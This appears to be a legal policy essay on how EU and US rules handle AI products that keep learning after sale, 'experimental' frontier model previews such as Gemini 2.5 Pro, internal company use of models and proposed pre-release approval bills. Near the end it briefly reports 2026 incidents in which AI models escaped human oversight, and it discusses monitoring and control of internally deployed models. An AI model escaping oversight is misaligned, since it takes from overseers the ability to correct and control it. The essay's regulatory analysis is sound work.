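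Under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company doing a new assessment can reuse tests and documents for anything the change doesn't affect. So if version C needs a new assessment, the company can concentrate on why Sorter has become worse at ranking women.

The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* promises guidance on substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the guidance list changes that do and don't count, as existing EU guidance on medical software does. CERRE also gives an example of a problem that looking at one system at a time can miss. A hospital's risk-scoring program gets a planned update that makes it more accurate. Another company's monitoring program, which uses the scores to set its alarms, may then perform worse although nobody has changed it. Sorter could cause similar trouble if employers feed its scores into other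 hiring software.

### A product on sale that is still collecting training data

Sorter's use after release cannot count as real-world testing under the Act. Such testing must be temporary, and under Article 60 it must happen before the system goes on the market or into service. Sorter will collect training data for as long as the company sells it. The Act has rules for systems that keep learning once they are on the market, but no separate category for systems whose ordinary use also serves to develop them.

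This makes a large difference to applicants:

| | During an Article 60 test | After release |
|---|---|---|
| What applicants learn | That this is a test, its aims and how long it will last | That the employer uses a high-risk AI system |
| Can they refuse? | Yes | The Act gives them no right to |
| Can they challenge a recommendation? | They can ask for it to be reversed | They can ask the employer to explain a decision that significantly affects them |
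| Time limit | Six months, or twelve with an extension | None |
| Who checks the system first? | A public authority approves the plan | The company |

Data protection law gives applicants separate rights over their personal data, including some protection from fully automated decisions. But under Recital 141, agreeing to a test is separate from agreeing to the use of one's data. After release, an applicant could object to the company's use of her file for training, and an experimental version could still rank her.

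On the contrary reading, there is no gap because the Act deals with learning after release through other duties. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that may show "adaptiveness after deployment", so legislators knew that some products would change. They required makers to manage risks throughout a system's life, deal with feedback loops, set the limits of learning in advance and monitor performance after sale. Makers must also report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, generally within 15 days. If the company finds that Sorter has been discriminating against women, it may have to tell the authorities.

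This reading is convincing about product safety, because good monitoring could catch a fault in month 20 that a six-month test would miss. The European Union weakened this protection slightly in 2026 by dropping a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The Commission now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, three months before the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools.

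It is less convincing about consent. Monitoring helps the company find out that Sorter has treated applicants badly, but it doesn't give applicants a choice beforehand. Defenders of the Act can reply that consent would be a poor safeguard here. If applicants who distrust AI refused, the company would learn less about them, and Sorter might treat them worse. It is also unclear what an applicant would be refusing, since the version that ranks her has already finished training. She has a much better reason to want a say when the company tries out a new version on her, or gives her place in the top 20 to someone else at random.

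The missing category matters for A/B tests, for example. The company might give a new version to half the employers and keep the old one for the rest, to see which recruiters prefer. The new version is within the declared limits, so the test seems to be ordinary use of a marketed product, and applicants don't have to agree to it.

But if adding video analysis is a substantial modification, version E is legally a new system that isn't yet on the market. The company would have to assess it before doing the same with it, or test it under Article 60 with the applicants' consent. This reading of the Act is sensible, but CERRE treats the status of A/B tests in marketed products as an open question. The Commission has also said that companies want clearer guidance on the exclusion in Article 2(8).

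### Liability for what a product learns after sale

If a product hurts someone because of what it learned after sale, compensation is a matter for liability law, not the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, the EU's product liability rules date from 1985 and were updated in 2024. The update, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products released after December 9, 2026.

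Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. That defence made sense for products that don't change after sale, such as toasters, but it could protect the maker of a learning product from liability for anything the product learned later.

Under the new directive, judges deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. While the maker still controls the product, for example by supplying updates, it also can't use the old defence for defects caused by the software or updates, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

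Suppose a home robot like NEO carries pans safely when it leaves the factory. Eight months later, its maker retrains it on data from other households, and after the update it spills boiling water on a guest. The guest has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the burn, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can't defend itself by saying the robot was safe on the day it was sold, or that the guest never bought the robot or agreed to anything.

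The directive also treats a substantially modified product as newly released, and learning alone can substantially modify a product. The usual ten-year limit on claims then restarts.

These rules will rarely help people whom Sorter treats unfairly. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, whose sellers will be liable for harm to people but not for customers' financial losses. An applicant who misses out on a job because of Sorter's bias would usually have to sue the employer under discrimination law.

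People hurt during a test may also find it harder to claim compensation. Article 60 leaves the company liable for any damage under existing law. But a maker can defend itself against a claim under the directive by proving that it never placed the product on the market, and under the AI Act a proper real-world test doesn't count as placing on the market. A court might decide that this definition applies only to the AI Act. Otherwise, the injured person would have to rely on national law and might need to prove that the company was at fault. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing.

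Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026. It is unclear how many will meet the deadline. In a country that is late, an injured person generally can't use the directive itself to sue a private company, so the 1985 rules may still apply.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault caused harm through AI, including discrimination. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October 2026 that members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to revive such rules. One Green member compared AI to other products: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is imperfect for a rejected applicant, because the new product rules cover an exploding charger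 but not a biased ranking.

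## Frontier models released as experiments

Under the EU AI Act, a company can't avoid its duties by calling a release a beta or offering it for free. American states have only recently begun to regulate the release of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers often first release these models to the public as an "experiment" or a "preview". Google did so in March 2025 with its best model and published no safety report at the time. California now requires a report when a company deploys a frontier model, but not when it shares the model mainly to develop or evaluate it.

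### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on March 25, 2025. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) introduced the model family as the company's most intelligent and reported that the experimental version had debuted in first place on LMArena, a website where the public compares models. Google gave paying subscribers access first and opened it to everyone else within a week.

Google published no model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google hadn't published one because the release was experimental. She said Google used such releases to get feedback and improve a model before its full launch, and that it had already tested this model for safety.

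In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (April 9, 2025) reported that Google had apparently broken promises to the US government and at international summits. In July 2023, Google and six other companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports, including safety evaluations, on all significant new models they released publicly.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on April 16, 22 days after the model's release. In it, Google said a detailed technical report would come only after the 2.5 models became generally available, which happened in June. An expert quoted by Kahn and Nolan (2025) called the card "meager" and "worrisome". *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reported that other experts found too little in the card to assess the model's risks. In August, 60 British parliamentarians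 accused Google of breaking its promises. The company replied that it was keeping them and that its models went through rigorous safety checks.

The critics were right that the White House promise covered this release. The promise made no exception for experiments, and Google could hardly deny that giving everyone its best model was a significant public release. Google had a better argument about timing, because the promise set no deadline, but a report published three weeks late can't help people who have already been using the model.

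The label "experimental" is weak evidence of how finished the model was. Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* announced a paid "public preview" for developers, with higher usage limits, while the experimental version stayed free. Google had called the model "Preview" in April, but renamed it "Experimental (03-25)" in a later edition of the model card to distinguish it from a version released in May.

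Payment made more difference to how Google could use people's data. Its terms for developers allowed it to use whatever they submitted to its free services, and the model's answers, to improve its products and develop its machine learning. Human reviewers could also read this material. Google promised not to use paying developers' prompts and answers to improve its products, and it extended that promise to free users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It is unclear how much data from the experimental release went into training later models.

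### California's definition of "deploy"

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026, so it did not apply to this release. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer deploys such a model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

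A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. If the developer has annual revenue above $500 million, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A model card with this information is enough. The law doesn't require anyone to approve the report before the developer releases the model.

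Under California law, a developer doesn't have to produce a report yet if a release counts as development or evaluation. A large developer must still follow its own published safety framework, and every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state. But the state doesn't limit how many people may use a model released this way, or for how long. Unlike a company testing self-driving cars in California, the developer doesn't need permission.

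### Three releases under SB 53

Suppose a large developer has a new frontier model and shares it in one of three ways.

| Release | Evidence of development or evaluation | Evidence of ordinary use | Is it deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid preview for 20 selected firms | The firms run agreed tests, report faults and lose access after six weeks | The firms use the model to serve their own customers | Depends mainly on what the firms do with it |
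| Free public preview | The developer trains its next version on the conversations | Anyone can join, and people use the model for their own work | Very likely |
| Unnamed model on a comparison site | Visitors compare its answers with another model's | Some visitors use the site as a free chatbot | Probably not |

SB 53 contains nothing about payment, so charging the 20 firms wouldn't settle whether the preview counts as deployment. A bank might pay for early access to find out whether the model can read loan documents. If the bank tries it on old documents and sends the results to the developer, the preview looks like evaluation. If the bank starts using the model to decide on real loans, it looks like a customer, even if the developer also learns from the bank's complaints.

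The free preview is the closest case to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developer could argue that it charges nothing and mainly wants conversations to train on, which is a way of developing the model. The wording slightly supports this argument, because the purpose in question seems to be the developer's reason for giving access, not the public's reason for accepting it.

But this argument would exempt far too much. A company that trains on its users' conversations by default could offer a chatbot to a hundred million people for years without the release counting as deployment. The legislature also instructed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which include giving the public timely information about risks. A court would therefore have good reason to treat an open preview as deployment.

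Even an honest developer might struggle to say which purpose is primary. Suppose its executives put 40% of the weight on attracting customers, 35% on collecting training data and 25% on finding faults. Attracting customers is the largest single purpose, but the other two, development and evaluation, together account for 60%. SB 53 doesn't specify whether to combine them.

The comparison site fits the exception most easily. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* reports that visitors to LMArena's Chatbot Arena see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The site converts these choices into ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental scored 1437, ahead of an OpenAI model with 1406. By the usual formula, a 31-point lead means that people would prefer Gemini's answer about 54% of the time.

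About 500 direct comparisons would make that preference twice its standard error. A developer that leaves an unnamed model on the site for a few thousand votes is plausibly measuring its quality. If the model stays for months after its rating has settled, evaluation becomes a weaker explanation. The exception also disadvantages visitors, because they can't look up the safety report for a model whose name they don't know, even if one exists.

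### Who would have to prove the purpose

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under these rules, and only against a large developer. SB 53 doesn't specify who must prove the purpose of a release. Since a plaintiff normally has to prove a violation, the attorney general might have to show that the developer was not mainly developing or evaluating its model. A court could instead treat the exception as a defence that the developer must prove, as California courts have often done with exemptions.

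Suppose a launch memo is half about collecting feedback and half about winning customers from a rival. If the evidence is evenly balanced, whoever has the burden of proof loses. SB 53 addresses mixed motives in whistleblower cases. If a whistleblower shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. There is no similar rule for the purpose of a release.

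The developer also holds most of the evidence, such as launch plans, sales targets and messages between executives. Employees who work on serious safety risks can report suspected violations to the attorney general without retaliation, but they may not have seen the marketing plan. A court could rely partly on what outsiders can observe, including who could sign up, how the company advertised the model and whether it collected any evaluations.

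The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of Google's size. A developer that cares about its reputation may therefore find it easier to publish the report than to argue about the exception.

### New York's original law and its replacement

New York's legislature first wrote a broader definition of deployment. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), a developer would have deployed a frontier model by using it or by making it available to others. The bill exempted training, developing or evaluating the model, but did not use the word "primary". If a release had several purposes, a court would have had to decide whether one exempt purpose was enough or all of them had to be exempt.

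The governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the amended act. It uses California's definition and exception almost word for word and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

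| | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does a company's own use count as deployment? | Yes, unless it falls under an exception | No |
| Exception for development and evaluation | Doesn't say "primary purpose" | Only if this is the primary purpose |
| May a developer deploy a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm? | No | No such ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

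The amended act has two advantages over California's law. Large developers must file a statement with a new state office, so officials know whom they are regulating. The office can also adopt rules to carry out the act, so it may be able to explain "primary purpose" before anyone goes to court. For example, it could list the records a developer should keep to show that a preview was an evaluation.

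### Models that a company uses itself

A company can also avoid deploying a model, in the legal sense, by keeping it for its own staff. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model can be fully operational inside a company, writing code or analysing customers' behaviour, while no outsider has access. It may also have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's computers than the public version.

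Laws in California and New York require large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and to send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. The frameworks must also cover how developers review those assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". But neither law defines "extensively", and the public report isn't due until the company gives the model to a third party. California's SB 53 doesn't define "third party", so it is unclear whether a sister company counts.

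Kwon and Casper think the states' schedule suits a model that changes in distinct steps. In their example, a company assesses a model in January, then spends February fine-tuning it every day and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, but the company can decide that no single change was large enough to disclose. The state receives a summary later, without the underlying test results.

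Internal use can produce training data much as a public release does. If 3,000 engineers each accept, correct or reject 50 of a model's code changes a day, the company collects 150,000 judgements that it can use as reward signals, while the engineers get useful work from the model. With enough staff, a company could run a cycle like Cursor's without any customers.

New York's original act would have covered some of this. It exempted developing "the frontier model", but not using one model to develop another. Read literally, it treated a company as deploying its current model if the company used that model to write training code for the next one. The amended act classifies this as internal use.

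Kwon and Casper discuss rules that wouldn't depend on whether a company calls something research. Duties could begin when staff rely on a model for important work, or when it gets access to sensitive systems. Regulators would find these conditions hard to check from outside, so another option is for duties to begin once the total computing power a company has used to run a model passes a set limit.

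Suppose the limit is 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a model needs 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token, and the company processes ten billion tokens a day. The company reaches the limit in 25 days, whether its staff are testing the model or using it for their work. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, since a harmless translation project could reach the limit before a risky experiment did.

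Congress has received proposals on internal use too. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators request a company's figures on AI-driven development, including work completed without human review. In September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

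### Approval before release

Under SB 53, a developer that wrongly calls its release an evaluation publishes a document late. The definition would matter much more if the developer needed permission to release the model. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering a power to block unsafe models by September 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three further proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* that were before Congress in early December. None of these proposals is law.

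- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before they release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The commerce secretary could block a release, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.
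- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations and let the government block dangerous models, but it would set no binding federal safety standards.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and expects approval in June. If an open preview counts as evaluation, the developer can give the model to millions of people in March, train on their conversations and win customers from its competitors. By June the regulator would be deciding whether to take away a product that people already depended on. If the preview counts as a release, nobody outside the company gets the model until June unless another exception applies.

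Slow approvals would give the developer an even stronger reason to call its release an evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a federal plan to require assessments before release would be effective only if the agency could keep up with them. It counted roughly five frontier developers. If each released six models a year and one team needed six weeks per review, the agency would need four teams to avoid a backlog.

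The July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copied California's "primary purpose" exception. It is unclear whether the revised version keeps it. The July bill would have made a wrong classification more expensive, with a penalty that Rep. Trahan's office (2026) put at up to $1 million per violation per day. For a report 22 days late, like Gemini's model card, the maximum would be $22 million instead of California's $1 million.

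That bill also defined a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Its examples included adding a feature and releasing the model's parameters, but not retraining on users' conversations. Officials would have had to write more detailed criteria. Without a rule on retraining, a developer might have argued that a model could learn from the public indefinitely without a new report.

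The SAFE AI Act would make the distinction between staff and outsiders less important, because it would also require tests before internal deployment. But someone would still have to decide when internal deployment begins. Engineers may try a model on a few tasks in April and depend on it by July without anyone having decided to deploy it.

### Early access as a safety measure

A licensing law would need an exception for evaluation. Independent organisations can't test a model before its release if giving them access counts as releasing it. Counting outside testing as release would also encourage developers to rely on their own staff, who may miss faults that a doctor or a security researcher would notice.

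Like any staged release, early access also exposes fewer people to a fault. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations. If 500 testers have 20 conversations each per day, they will encounter the fault about once a day, and they know to look for such problems. If ten million members of the public each have one conversation on the first day, about 1,000 of them will receive dangerous advice.

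In its May 2025 *Gemini 2.5* update, Google said it was taking extra time to run more safety evaluations and consult experts on Deep Think. In this mode, the model considers several hypotheses before it answers. Google gave trusted testers access before releasing Deep Think widely. This was more cautious than its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental two months earlier, which anyone could use. Open access gave Google far more feedback but did little to limit people's exposure to faults.

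Legislators could allow the first kind of access without exempting the second by setting conditions that outsiders can check, so that a regulator wouldn't have to work out what the developer's executives mainly wanted. The conditions might cap the number of testers and the length of the trial, require the developer to tell testers what it doesn't yet know about the model, and forbid open sign-up. The FDA and the EU already impose comparable conditions on trials of unapproved medical devices and high-risk AI. A cap would sometimes be too low to reveal rare faults, so the regulator would need the power to raise it.

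Fixed conditions can also help a developer that is honest about its purposes. Under SB 53, it can't be sure that a paid preview for 20 firms is exempt until a court interprets "primary purpose". With a published limit of, say, 50 firms and 90 days, it could plan the preview without having to predict which of its purposes a court would consider primary.

Independent monitors could check whether a developer kept to such limits. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called placing them inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. A monitor with access to launch plans and sign-up records could tell whether an "evaluation" had 50 testers or five million users, and whether anyone at the company was reading their feedback.
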